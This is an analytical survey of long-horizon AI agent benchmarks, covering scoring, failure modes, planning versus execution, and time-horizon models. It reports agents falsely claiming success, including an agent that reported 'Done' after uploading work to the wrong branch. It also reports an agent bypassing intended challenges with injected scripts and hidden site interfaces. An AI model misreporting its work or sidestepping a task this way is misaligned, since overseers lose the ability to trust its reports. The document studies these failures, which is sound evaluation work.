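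PaperBench (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, tests whether agents can reproduce 20 machine learning papers. It grades each attempt with a rubric tree that the original paper's authors helped to write. The tree divides the reproduction into main parts and then into specific requirements, 8,316 in total across the 20 papers. A model judge marks each requirement as met or not met, and the score at each higher level is a weighted average of the scores below it.

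PaperBench's requirements cover writing the code, running it and matching the published results. Agents did much better at writing code than at the other two. Reporting the three types separately shows this gap, while readers could take a single average to mean that an agent had reproduced a fifth of the science when it had mostly written untested code.

### Arbitrary weights and easy credit

One objection to partial credit is that the ranking may depend on weights chosen without much justification. Suppose a benchmark has two kinds of subtask, preparing the data and solving the main problem. Agent X averages 0.9 on the first and 0.3 on the second, while agent Y averages 0.5 and 0.6. X leads 0.60 to 0.55 with equal weights, but Y leads 0.57 to 0.50 if the main problem counts double.

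The objection wouldn't apply if X did at least as well as Y on both kinds of subtask, because no choice of weights could then put Y ahead. Developers can check how much the weights matter by ranking the models under several reasonable sets of weights. If the order changes easily, it is weak evidence about which model is better.

*ClawProBench* (2026) illustrates how much the choice of scoring method can matter by ranking 66 sets of results both by correctness alone and by a composite score that includes other components. The rankings mostly agree, with a Spearman correlation of 0.81, but one entry moves by 46 places. This comparison changes the score's components as well as their weights, so it probably overstates the effect of changing the weights alone.

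Another objection is that easy subtasks inflate the scores. The first LHTB seems to limit this fairly well. Its visible checks carry little weight, and nearly a third of runs scored below 0.05, so agents evidently don't get much credit just for starting. The reconstruction tasks in LHTB 2.0 are more open to the objection, because failed runs on them averaged more than half credit.

Inflation that is the same for every model doesn't change their order, but it does make the scores misleading. Developers could correct for it by grading the starting files, or a very simple solution, and treating that score as zero. If this baseline scores B, the adjusted score for a run with partial score R is:

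adjusted score = (R − B) / (1 − B)

For example, if the baseline B on the reconstruction tasks were 0.4, the average of 0.653 would become about 0.42. LHTB's repair tasks already include a weak baseline program, so measuring B for them would take little extra work.

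## Where unfinished runs go wrong

An agent can submit an expense claim with the wrong amount for several reasons. It may have planned the work badly, for example by filling in the form before reading the company's rules. It may have found the right amount and lost it 200 steps later, misread the receipt, or submitted the claim without checking it. A grader takes off the same points in each case, so researchers read the trajectory to find the cause. Their findings don't support a single explanation, and some of the most prominent figures cover only how a run ended.

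### How runs end

Li and colleagues sorted the failed runs on the first version of LHTB by how they ended. Of the 660 runs that scored below the 0.95 threshold, 518 (79%) reached the 90-minute limit with the agent still working. In another 124 (19%), the agent stopped on its own, and the remaining 3% ended with a harness error.

Most of the runs that hit the limit were far from complete. Their mean partial score was between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on the model. At a steady pace, an agent with a score of 0.35 after 90 minutes would need more than four hours in total to finish.

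The figure of 660 doesn't match the paper's other totals. 50 of the 782 runs passed, so there should be 732 failures. The missing 72 are probably the failures of Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed exactly 72 tasks between them and seem to have been added to the comparison after the July version of the paper. If so, the failure analysis leaves out the best model and one of the two tied for second.

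Li and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is completing long work, more than getting individual steps right. They contrast LHTB with Terminal-Bench 2.0, where earlier analyses found many execution errors, such as repeating steps or disobeying instructions. But timeouts are also common on the shorter tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Buchanan and colleagues found that they accounted for more than half of failed trials, and about 68% with some harnesses.

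On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 completed just 14 tasks in 108 runs, but a shortage of steps or time substantially limited it in only one run. On LHTB, timeouts were the most common ending for every model in the analysis, including GPT-5.5. The share of timeouts evidently depends heavily on the budget and the kind of task.

### Different causes of a timeout

A run can reach the time limit because the agent follows a bad plan, because each step is slow, or because it keeps repeating work. In LHTB 2.0, Li and colleagues measured an average of 141 seconds per step for Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 and 23 seconds for MiniMax M3. When hy4 solved a task, it took a median of 58 steps, compared with 218 for MiniMax M3. At those speeds, 58 steps take hy4 about 136 minutes, and 218 steps take MiniMax M3 about 84 minutes. An hy4 run can therefore reach the three-hour limit even on a fairly direct route to the solution.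 A MiniMax M3 run that reaches the limit has had time for about 470 steps.

Slow steps may still be related to planning. Agents spent between 48% and 76% of each run waiting for the model, and the model may have spent some of that time reasoning about what to do next, although a slow server would produce the same figures.

Repetition is also hard to interpret. Runs with long streaks of repeated commands tended to score lower, and runs with more file editing tended to score higher. But among the 800 runs that failed after using the full three hours, these measures didn't reliably show which had made more progress. Some repetition is useful, since a programmer may run the same test after every change. The two best models differed in how often they repeated commands. In the first 40 steps of runs of at least that length, 50% of GPT-5.6 Sol's commands repeated an earlier one, compared with 28%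 of GPT-6 Astra's.

*CLI-Universe* (2026) describes a much clearer case of wasted work. The agent had to download and compile an old version of POV-Ray, a graphics program. It ran the same few commands for 357 turns, including 165 download requests and 151 searches of the file system. Around turn 150 it reasoned that it should switch to another website, and then it sent the same request as before. The agent never tried another route even though it had thought of one, so it failed at acting on its decision rather than at planning.

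In another run from the same work, the environment cut off every command after 120 seconds, and even a command to print one word timed out. The agent concluded that the computer was slow and asked for longer and longer limits, up to 20 hours. None of its 163 commands succeeded. The environment was faulty, but the agent also misdiagnosed the problem and kept trying a fix that wasn't working.

Under the failure rubric in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), if a run times out and its unfinished work also contains a bug or a wrong answer, the judge should record both problems. The timeout label then describes how the run ended, without establishing why it failed.

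Runs that fail for the same reason can also end differently. *PlanBench-XL* (2026), which tests how agents plan with large collections of tools, found that agents often made some progress, drifted off a workable path and failed to return to it, even when they had already retrieved tools that would have helped. The way these failed runs ended varied by model family. A count of timeouts and early stops could therefore put two runs with the same planning failure in separate categories.

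Few LHTB 2.0 runs failed because the agent undid earlier progress. This happened in 65 runs, about 6% of the total, though 54 of them continued until the time limit without recovering.

### False finishes and completion claims

On the first LHTB, agents ended 124 runs themselves, and only 14 of these were false finishes. The 17 models had 90 near-misses in total, so in most near-misses the agent was probably still working when time ran out.

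Seven of the 14 false finishes come from one task, the legal work with 70 stages, where seven models stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. Li and colleagues attribute false finishes to weak self-verification. But an agent that had answered every stage would have had little obvious reason to continue. It would have lost points because of wrong answers rather than unfinished work, though it could have used the remaining time to check its answers.

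In other runs, the agent stopped early with much more work left. Kimi K2.7 Code averaged a score of 0.51 and Kimi K2.6 only 0.11 in the runs they ended themselves. These averages don't show whether the agents gave up or wrongly believed they had finished.

In LHTB 2.0, 92% of completion claims came in runs that never passed. This figure can exaggerate agents' overconfidence because only 16.8% of runs passed. If every run had included exactly one claim, 83% would still have come in runs that never passed. The harness also lets an agent continue after a false claim, so a single failed run can contribute many claims. MiniMax M3 averaged 58 per unsolved run.

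GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol made their first claims after a median of seven and eight minutes, respectively. Several weaker models waited between 1.5 and 2.5 hours. These rules penalize early claims only slightly, so agents may have been using claims partly to test their work. The share of runs in which the first claim was false would therefore measure overconfidence better than the share of all claims that were false.

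False claims of success are common on shorter tasks too. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps where the grader inspects a database. Among agents that announce completion, 75.8% of failures came with a claim of success. The rate of false success was higher on easier tasks, because agents explored little before claiming to be done. Agents can make poor stopping decisions on tasks of any length, though a long task may give them more to check.

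Agents may also run real checks that don't test the requirement. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the work to the wrong branch, so the pull request (the proposed code change it was supposed to update) never received it. The tests provided useful evidence about the code, but they didn't check where it was uploaded.

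The problem persists in recent models, even with generous time limits. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gave coding agents chains of 5 to 15 requests, with two to four hours for each. Every request after the first built on the agent's own earlier code. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, completing the whole chain in 18.5% of attempts. Failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations.

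Weak checking may also help explain why audit-and-repair tasks, such as the climate pipeline, are so difficult. Of the 23 audit-and-repair tasks in LHTB 2.0, 12 (52%) were not solved by any model, compared with 12 of the other 54 tasks (22%). On nine tasks no model scored above 0.2, and eight of those were audit-and-repair.

Li and colleagues infer that the difficulty is sustained debugging and repair, because a run missing only its final step would score higher. The agent may also have trouble finding the faults, which it must do before it can plan repairs.

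### Missed and outdated information

When an agent fails a task with changing instructions, the changes may not be the cause, because the agent may have failed earlier or avoided the difficulty with a shortcut. Yuan and colleagues therefore examined runs by Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3 and labeled how each run fared on the challenges built into the task. The label was "handled" if the agent reached the challenge and dealt with it, "blocked" if it reached the challenge and failed because of it, and "untested" otherwise. GPT-5.5 reached a passing score in a browser game by injecting a script that read the screen and sent the inputs. They labeled this run "untested" because the agent had avoided having to react to a moving screen.

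Yuan and colleagues conclude that agents are weakest at recovering and maintaining hidden state, meaning information the instruction doesn't directly provide. They group four of the ten challenges under this heading: inferring unstated information, tracking many items, resolving conflicts between sources and keeping up with changes. They describe these four as the lowest-scoring, but the raw partial scores don't support that.

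| Challenge | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring unstated information | 43 | 50.4% | 47.3% |
| Tracking many items | 43 | 52.5% | 50.6% |
| Resolving conflicting sources | 39 | 48.0% | 51.4% |
| Keeping up with changes | 10 | 45.1% | 46.2% |
| Combining several sources | 46 | 52.9% | 52.4% |
| Visual and spatial precision | 45 | 43.9% | 51.2% |
| Editing images, video, audio or 3D models | 30 | 44.0% | 47.0% |
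| Following a tutorial | 22 | 43.2% | 37.5% |
| Acting on a moving screen | 6 | 36.1% | 57.8% |
| Asking the user | 6 | 52.0% | 43.1% |

Both models average about 49% on the whole benchmark. Opus 4.7 scored lower on four of the other challenges than on any of the hidden-state ones, and GPT-5.5 did worst at following tutorials and asking the user. Many tasks involve several challenges at once, so these averages can't isolate the effect of any one challenge. Any claim that the models are especially weak on hidden state must therefore be based on the blocked labels, which require a judgment about why each run failed.

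The purchase-order task described earlier, in which the manager changes the rules while the agent is working, illustrates this weakness. Three models failed the task in different ways. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the form intact but missed a late approval for a Salesforce purchase. MiniMax M3 missed the same approval, changed the protected row and included requests that the manager had rejected.

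Only some of these failures are plausibly planning problems. An agent that knows about a new rule but doesn't revise its decisions has failed to replan, but one that never reads the message about it has no reason to replan. GPT-5.5 would have spoiled the form by overwriting the row even if every purchasing decision had been right.

Agents can also lose information they have already found. In a September talk on *OSWorld 2.0*, Mengqi Yuan, one of its developers, said that agents often pass a difficult checkpoint and then fail an easier one. Yuan attributed this to memory, saying that an agent may read a number near the start and get it wrong by step 300. A wrong number in the final form could also come from misreading the source, so the error can be attributed to memory only if the trajectory shows that the agent once had the correct value.

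One recorded run of the expense claim lasted 493 steps and earned 0.76. The agent gathered the evidence first, then wrote a program to assemble the attachments and submitted the claim. It lost points for location errors in the daily allowances and for a few missing images. The agent worked in a sensible order, and a careful final check might have caught these mistakes.

### Little effort on repair

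Yuan and colleagues also measured how agents divide their effort among activities. Every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovery and repair combined. Opus 4.7 spent under 2% on recovery and about 3% on repair. Checking results took about 10% across the models.

They argue that more monitoring and self-repair should bring large gains. The low share fits their account of agents that rarely go back to fix mistakes, but it doesn't show how much repair would be enough. Extra effort helps only if the agent correctly identifies what went wrong. Of the four models in the table below, MiniMax M3 put the most effort into recovery and repair and had the lowest average score.

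GPT-5.5 also labeled the behavior in each run, and people verified the labels. A run could have several.

| Behavior present in the run | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible result with inexact details | 85.2% | 84.3% | 89.8% | 95.4% |
| Stopped or claimed completion too early | 83.3% | 79.6% | 77.8% | 75.0% |
| Repeated recovery attempts without converging | 56.5% | 90.7% | 81.5% | 95.4% |
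| Planning errors or goal drift | 48.1% | 53.7% | 41.7% | 81.5% |
| Trouble interpreting the screen | 20.4% | 46.3% | 52.8% | 61.1% |
| Substantially limited by steps or time | 0.9% | 24.1% | 12.0% | 31.5% |

For the three stronger models, inexact results and early stopping are more common than planning errors, but planning errors or goal drift still appear in roughly half of their runs. That category includes inconsistent plans and work on the wrong subgoal, but also runs in which the agent lost track of one of the task's constraints, which could be a memory failure.

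The labels record whether a behavior occurred, not how much it mattered. Repeated recovery attempts appear in 90.7% of Opus 4.7's runs, but in the separate analysis of effort, repetitive churn almost never took more than 2% of any model's budget.

### Perception and timing

Some desktop tasks are hard for agents because of what they can see and how quickly they can act. In a hotel-booking task, an advertisement keeps moving. The agent takes a screenshot, locates the close button and clicks, but by then the button has moved. A better plan wouldn't solve this problem. Opus 4.7 eventually got past the advertisement, while GPT-5.5 found the website's hidden programming interfaces and used them to reach the checkout page. GPT-5.5's high score on moving screens in the earlier table is therefore weak evidence that it can time its actions.

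In another task, the agent has to cover every spider in a video game recording with black boxes. One agent chose a suitable program, kept the video's length and frame count, and wrote a script to place 14 boxes. At about 8.5 seconds, it put a box on the right side of the picture when the spider was on the left. Elsewhere it covered too much of the background. It scored 0.69, losing credit mostly because its vision was imprecise.

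Tasks can be hard for agents even when people find them short and fairly easy. Yuan and colleagues looked at tasks that take a skilled person less than 30 minutes. The average agent score was below 0.3 on 44.4% of them and above 0.7 on only 11.1%. These tasks may still require many actions from an agent.

### Disagreement about causes

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to find the earliest decisive error in failed runs from five web and desktop benchmarks. After setting aside runs with wrong or unclear verdicts, they had 122 genuine failures.

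| Group | Cause | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and specification (35.2%) | Violated the instructions | 18 |
| | Repeated a plan without finding an alternative | 20 |
| | Relied on a feature that didn't exist | 5 |
| Execution (13.9%) | Chose the wrong place or control on the screen | 9 |
| | Used a tool incorrectly | 6 |
| | Lost earlier information | 2 |
| Verification and feedback (39.3%) | Repeated an action that had no effect | 36 |
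| | Stopped too early | 8 |
| | Checked wrongly or not at all | 4 |
| Other or ambiguous (11.5%) | | 14 |

The most common failure was not noticing that actions had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen kept showing "No Results". Dong and colleagues count repetition as a feedback failure if the agent had a workable plan but didn't notice that its actions had no effect, and as a planning failure if it couldn't come up with another approach.

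That distinction affects 56 of the 122 runs and is difficult to make from a trajectory. Moving three runs from feedback to planning would make planning the largest group. Planning's share of the total would fall to 19% if all 56 counted as feedback failures, or rise to 65% if they all counted as planning failures. The two model judges agreed only moderately about causes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.41, although people reviewed every disagreement.

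These runs also come from older benchmarks with shorter tasks, including the first OSWorld, where agents needed about 30 steps. Only two failures involved lost information, perhaps because agents have less to remember in a short task.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) offers stronger, direct evidence that planning matters more on longer tasks. It analyzed more than 3,100 trajectories in several domains and found that as tasks grew longer, forgetting and planning errors, especially in planning the parts of a task, became the main causes of failure. Early planning errors affected later actions, and a growing context made it harder for agents to retain constraints.

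*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* classified 6,967 mistakes in failed software and computer-use runs. Of these, 45.1% concerned actions and 24.0% planning, but the most frequent mistakes were not the ones that caused failure. For example, if an agent makes one bad plan and then ten wrong clicks while following it, the count will include ten action mistakes and only one planning mistake, even if the plan caused the failure. Agents rarely corrected their first mistake. They either didn't notice it or noticed it and didn't undo it.

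Failure shares can also mislead when an agent improves. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) reviewed samples of 50 failed runs for each method and dataset, including runs with an explicit planning method called FLARE. With FLARE, a smaller share of failures came from early choices that looked attractive but ruined the agent's later chances, and a larger share came from loops and premature stops. The share of loops and premature stops can rise even if their number stays the same. For example, if 60 of 100 failures come from shortsighted choices and better planning removes 40 of those, the other 40 failures rise from 40% to 67% of the total.

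## Whether the missing skill is planning

Reviewers disagree about which mistakes count as bad planning, so their labels can't settle whether planning is the main weakness. Several research groups have tested this more directly by giving agents a plan, dividing the work for them or changing the length of a task, then measuring the effect on their results.

Planning includes choosing, ordering and revising steps, and deciding how much time to spend on each. Execution means carrying out known steps. In the expense claim, deciding to read the company's rules before opening the form is planning, and copying an amount from a receipt into the right box is execution. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) separates both from knowledge, such as which account code applies to a taxi fare. Experiments can't always separate planning from knowledge, because a written plan usually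 contains some knowledge. If an agent is given a plan that identifies the file with the bug, it may do better even if it had no trouble planning.

### Plans and test results for long programming tasks

In *LongCLI-Bench*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave agents plans for 20 long programming tasks. The team chose the tasks from 958 university assignments and 50 workflows from real research and engineering, discarding most of them largely because OpenAI's Codex could already do them. The remaining tasks take experts more than 1,000 minutes on average. A run passes only if it passes every test in two sets, one that checks the new requirements and one that checks that the agent hasn't broken existing features.

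Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had the best pass rate without help, 16.7%. Opus 4.6 satisfied an average of 50.7% of the steps in the new requirements. Most runs scored below 30% for only four of the nine models, GPT-5.2-Codex and the three open-weight ones, although Feng and colleagues conclude that most runs stall before 30% completion. For Opus 4.6, 38.3% of runs scored that low. Low scores also don't establish their other conclusion, that critical failures often come early, because an agent can attempt every part of a task and get most of them wrong.

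They then gave two agents several kinds of help.

| Help | GPT-5.3-Codex, pass rate | Claude Opus 4.6, pass rate | Opus 4.6, step score | Opus 4.6, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 16.7% | 50.7% | 17.6 |
| Test results and further attempts | 40.0% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 43.8 |
| A plan | 41.7% | 58.3% | 65.4% | 15.4 |
| Human guidance on request | 45.0% | 58.3% | 67.4% | 39.6 |
| A plan and human guidance | 50.0% | 61.7% | 69.3% | 35.4 |

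The plans gave the key stages of the work but no code. In the guidance setting, the agent could choose when to ask a person for help, up to three times per task, and the person would explain what to do next but would not write code. In the setting that Feng and colleagues call self-correction, agents saw the test results from one attempt and tried to improve on them in the next, for three rounds in total.

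The plan more than tripled Opus 4.6's pass rate, which is strong evidence that agents benefit from better plans. But test results without a plan helped almost as much. The two kinds of help differ by 3.3 points, which is two runs if each agent attempted every task three times. The paper's abstract calls the gains from self-correction "marginal", which doesn't fit an increase of 38 points.

Most of that increase must have come from the feedback and the chance to build on earlier work, because Opus 4.6 passed only 25% of the tasks at least once when it made three independent attempts without seeing test results. If an agent succeeds after learning which tests failed, it could evidently find a workable approach, or at least correct a bad one. On many of these tasks, Opus 4.6 may have needed accurate information about its mistakes as much as a plan. The plan's clearest advantage was speed, because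 it gave a similar pass rate in about a third of the time.

The scores of failed runs also give some reason to doubt that early stalls come from poor planning. Opus 4.6's failed runs averaged about 41% on the new requirements without a plan, but only 17% with one, calculated as (0.654 − 0.583) / (1 − 0.583). The plan seems to have helped many half-finished runs finish but done little for those that barely got started. Confirming this would require scores for individual runs. GPT-5.3-Codex doesn't show the same pattern, as its failed runs averaged 34% without a plan and 30% with one.

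Feng and colleagues built a working solution for every task before anyone wrote a plan for it. Their plans could therefore contain knowledge that the agent lacked, and the experiment had no condition that gave the agent this knowledge without also giving it an order of steps.

### Divided work and demonstrations

*OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) covers repetitive desktop work, such as entering a stack of receipts into one expense report. Its 100 tasks each take people roughly 50 to 200 steps. Human testers finished 82.6% of the tasks. The best agent, GPT-5.4 with its built-in computer-use ability, finished only 11.5%, although it correctly handled 51.4% of the subtasks (individual items, such as a single receipt).

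Wu and colleagues tried two kinds of help on Agent S2.5, a harness running GPT-5, which got 25.3% of subtasks right by itself. In one, a copy of the agent split the job into a separate instruction for each item, and a fresh copy then carried out each instruction. Subtask success fell to 16.0%.

One expense report shows how this division could do harm. Four copies entered their receipts correctly. The fifth wrongly decided to delete the receipts already uploaded, looked for the files in the wrong folder and gave up. The sixth, which had no information about the fifth's mistake, opened a form with the numbers already filled in and misread its instruction as a request to upload a file.

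In the other version, the agent had a record of a person doing a few of the items, and its subtask success rose to 41.2%. A full recording of even one item took about 30 steps and nine million tokens, which was too long for the model's context, so Wu and colleagues condensed it into a graph with a short description of each step. The agent could always read the descriptions but saw screenshots only for the steps closest to what it was about to do.

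Dividing the work left each copy less to plan, but the results got worse. A good plan might still help, because a model made the division and the fresh copies lost track of earlier errors. The demonstration taught the agent how to handle each item, which requires both ordering the actions correctly and understanding an unfamiliar form. Without a demonstration, an agent clicked the button for uploading a receipt before it had read any receipts, then invented a date and an amount. This was a planning error within a single item. The demonstration may have helped by preventing such errors or only by explaining the form.

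Even strong agents sometimes failed to keep track of the whole job. GPT-5.4 entered two of the five supporting files for an insurance claim, then moved on to the final email, which it didn't send. Wu and colleagues attribute such failures to weak global planning, and this run fits that description better than most.

In *ChainWorld*, Siu, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test of how well agents manage several tasks. They joined tasks from the first OSWorld into 347 chains of two, three or four, and kept the original graders. In one condition, the agent received the whole chain at once, with a total of 75 steps per task to divide as it liked. In the other, it received one task at a time, with 75 steps for each, so it didn't have to keep track of the list or divide the steps between tasks.

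| Model | Chains completed, all tasks at once | Chains completed, one at a time | Tasks completed, all at once | Tasks completed, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 31% | 49% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11% | 17% | 32% | 50% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 5% | 10% | 23% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 2% | 18% | 23% |

GPT-5.5 completed twice as many chains when it got the tasks one at a time, which suggests that managing the whole list was a burden. Part of the gain may come from the grading, though. In that condition, the grader checked each task as soon as the agent finished it, so any damage it did later didn't count. When the agent got all the tasks at once, the grader checked them only at the end.

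The large gap between tasks completed and chains completed arises mostly because every task in a chain must succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If GPT-5.5 had an independent 63% chance on each task, it would complete about 27% of the chains, assuming equal numbers of each length. It completed 31%. For tasks given all at once, the same calculation predicts 14%, and the result was 15%. These results can be explained without any special weakness at finishing long jobs.

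The low scores on individual tasks are harder to explain. Leading agents score around 80% on the original OSWorld tasks, compared with GPT-5.5's 63% and 49% here. The chains use only about half of those tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a short task becomes harder inside a longer session. In most of the failures Siu and colleagues examined, the agent produced the right kind of file but got a detail wrong, which looks more like poor execution or checking than poor planning.

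Scores also didn't fall steadily as chains got longer. When GPT-5.5 received everything at once, it completed 24% of chains with two tasks, 4% of those with three and 13% of those with four. Each model attempted each chain only once per condition, so some of this variation is probably due to chance.

### Carrying out known steps

An agent can fail a long task even when it has a perfect plan. Sinha and colleagues showed this with a task that requires no planning. They gave a model a list of common words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model was given both the plan (which words to look up) and the knowledge it needed (their numbers), so it only had to carry out the steps.

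Nearly all the models got the first step right, but their totals soon went wrong. By turn 15, Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, had a correct record in fewer than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have had a perfect record in 86% of them, so its accuracy must have been lower. Sinha and colleagues found that its accuracy per turn also fell as the exercise went on.

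Sinha and colleagues suspected that models make more mistakes after seeing their own mistakes, so they replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. With a fully correct history, the largest models were almost perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy dropped as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning and also report it on existing agent benchmarks, including one in which agents shop on a simulated website.

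These models had to answer immediately. When Qwen3 models could write out their reasoning first, the effect disappeared, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Reasoning also made models much better at doing many steps in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage more than six.

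Newer models probably do better still. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes tests in which Astra had to answer without writing out its reasoning. Astra did much better than earlier models on tasks that need several mental steps in a row, such as following a chain of look-ups, and came close to the maximum score on the whole set. These tests differ from the running total, but they also measure how reliably a model carries out known steps.

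Reasoning models can still be less accurate when a task is longer. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, ran four experiments with two open reasoning models. Each model did the same opening steps twice, once as a complete task and once as the first half of a task twice as long. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate on those steps in the longer task. The extra steps came later, so errors made in them can't be the cause. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the effect.

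Together, these experiments show that execution errors alone can make a long task fail, but not that they cause most failures on the main benchmarks. An OSWorld 2.0 run usually involves a few hundred actions, far fewer than the additions GPT-5 could handle. But reading a crumpled receipt or clicking a moving button is much harder than adding two numbers. In real work, the difficulty of each step also depends on the plan, because the actions on one route to a result may be far more delicate than those on another.

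### Small error rates over hundreds of steps

If an agent has the same chance p of getting each step right, and a single error ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is p^n. It has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps.

| Success per step | Steps completed with a 50% chance | Chance of completing 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 5% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 22% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 74% |

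Halving an agent's error rate from 1% to 0.5% doubles the length of task it can handle, but would barely change its score on a short test. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that slow progress on short benchmarks can hide rapid progress on long tasks.

The same formula can estimate the success rate per action from the completion rate. Claude Opus 4.7, taking one action at a time, completed 13.9% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks with an average of 318 actions. A success rate of about 99.4% per action would produce that result (0.994^318 ≈ 0.15). The low completion rate could therefore come from an agent with sound plans and very reliable steps, or equally well from one that executes perfectly but chooses a plan that could not work for 86% of the tasks.

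The formula doesn't account for agents fixing their own errors. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps but fixes half of those errors before they do any harm. Its effective error rate is then 0.5%, and its chance of completing 300 steps rises from 5% to 22%. If it fixes nine errors in ten, the chance is 74%. An agent can therefore become much better at long tasks by fixing more of its errors, without planning better or making fewer mistakes.

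### Half-lives and time horizons

The same reasoning can apply to time instead of steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR measures a task's length by how long people need to complete it, then fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate.

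In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of about one hour. These estimates predate the leading models of late 2026. The 14.5-hour estimate is also uncertain. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. METR (2026) had warned in January that even its updated set contained relatively few tasks that were hard for the newest models.

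The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for METR's curves in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). A longer task has more steps that could end the attempt, so an agent might face the same risk of failure, or hazard, in every minute of human work. Success would then decline like a radioactive substance:

success rate = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time a person needs and h is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% horizon. An agent with a half-life of two hours would succeed on 71% of one-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks.

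If the hazard rate were constant, the 80% horizon would be about a third as long as the 50% horizon. METR's original paper found a larger gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter. Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of one hour, about 14 times shorter than its 50% horizon. A constant hazard rate would have given it an 80% horizon of 4.7 hours, so it failed short tasks much more often than a constant rate predicts.

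Later analyses added a parameter that lets the hazard rise or fall, and found that the hazard falls. Ord accepted this correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. If agents really become less likely to fail as they proceed, that would be evidence against the idea that errors accumulate during a run. It might mean, for example, that the riskiest decisions come early, when an agent chooses its approach.

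Zhao shows that the curves can't support that conclusion, because differences between tasks can produce the same shape. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half of the tasks and ten hours on the rest. Its overall success rate is 74% on ten-minute tasks, 47% on one-hour tasks and 44% on two-hour tasks. The hazard seems to drop sharply after the first hour, although it is constant for each kind of task. Success curves like METR's are compatible with a hazard that falls, stays level or rises during a run. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports a rising hazard in its own experiments.

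If failures came from independent slips, repeated runs of the same task would often end differently. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of sets of repeated runs had the same result every time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Many failures must therefore come from something about the task and the agent that stays the same from run to run. The agent might lack a workable approach, which would be a planning problem, but it could equally lack a piece of knowledge or be unable to read a certain kind of image.

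### What happens as tasks get longer

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* describes an attempt to lengthen tasks without changing what kind of task they are. The researchers added steps that an agent can't skip, such as permission checks or additional filters, to operating-system and database tasks. For web tasks and simulated robots, they combined separate tasks into one. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which are weak by late-2026 standards. Success declined gradually and then dropped sharply, and on web tasks the drop came after very little lengthening.

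This design weakens the researchers' conclusion that longer tasks fail mainly because of planning errors and forgetting. They measured length by nested goals and branches, so longer tasks also required more decisions. Planning and execution both became harder, and the drop in success doesn't show how much each contributed. Their evidence for planning errors comes from labels that a model judge gave to failed runs, which people checked on 40 trajectories.

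The study's judge put 72.5% of failures under "process-level" risks, a group that includes planning errors but also misunderstood instructions, unnoticed changes in the environment and the effects of earlier mistakes. The study gives a reason to suspect that poor planning causes failures on longer tasks. To test that, the researchers would have had to give the agents a better plan and see whether they succeeded.

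In the June results for OSWorld 2.0, completion rates also fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks under 45 minutes, and no model in that comparison completed one longer than 163 minutes. *OSWORLD 2.0* attributes the decline to the demands of coordinating applications and tracking information over a long run.

Those demands may well contribute, but the zero success rate on the longest tasks could occur without them. If an agent had a 22% chance of completing a 30-minute task and faced the same risk of failure in every minute, its chance on a 150-minute task would be about 0.05% (0.22^5 ≈ 0.0005). An agent that fails most short tasks will fail nearly all long ones even if length brings no new difficulty, so the success rate on the short tasks is more surprising than the zero on the longest ones.

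METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of 14.5 hours on software tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, its successor Opus 4.7 completed less than a quarter of tasks under 45 minutes. The benchmarks differ in grading as well as subject, but a gap this large means that the time a person needs for a task is a poor guide to an agent's chances across different kinds of work.

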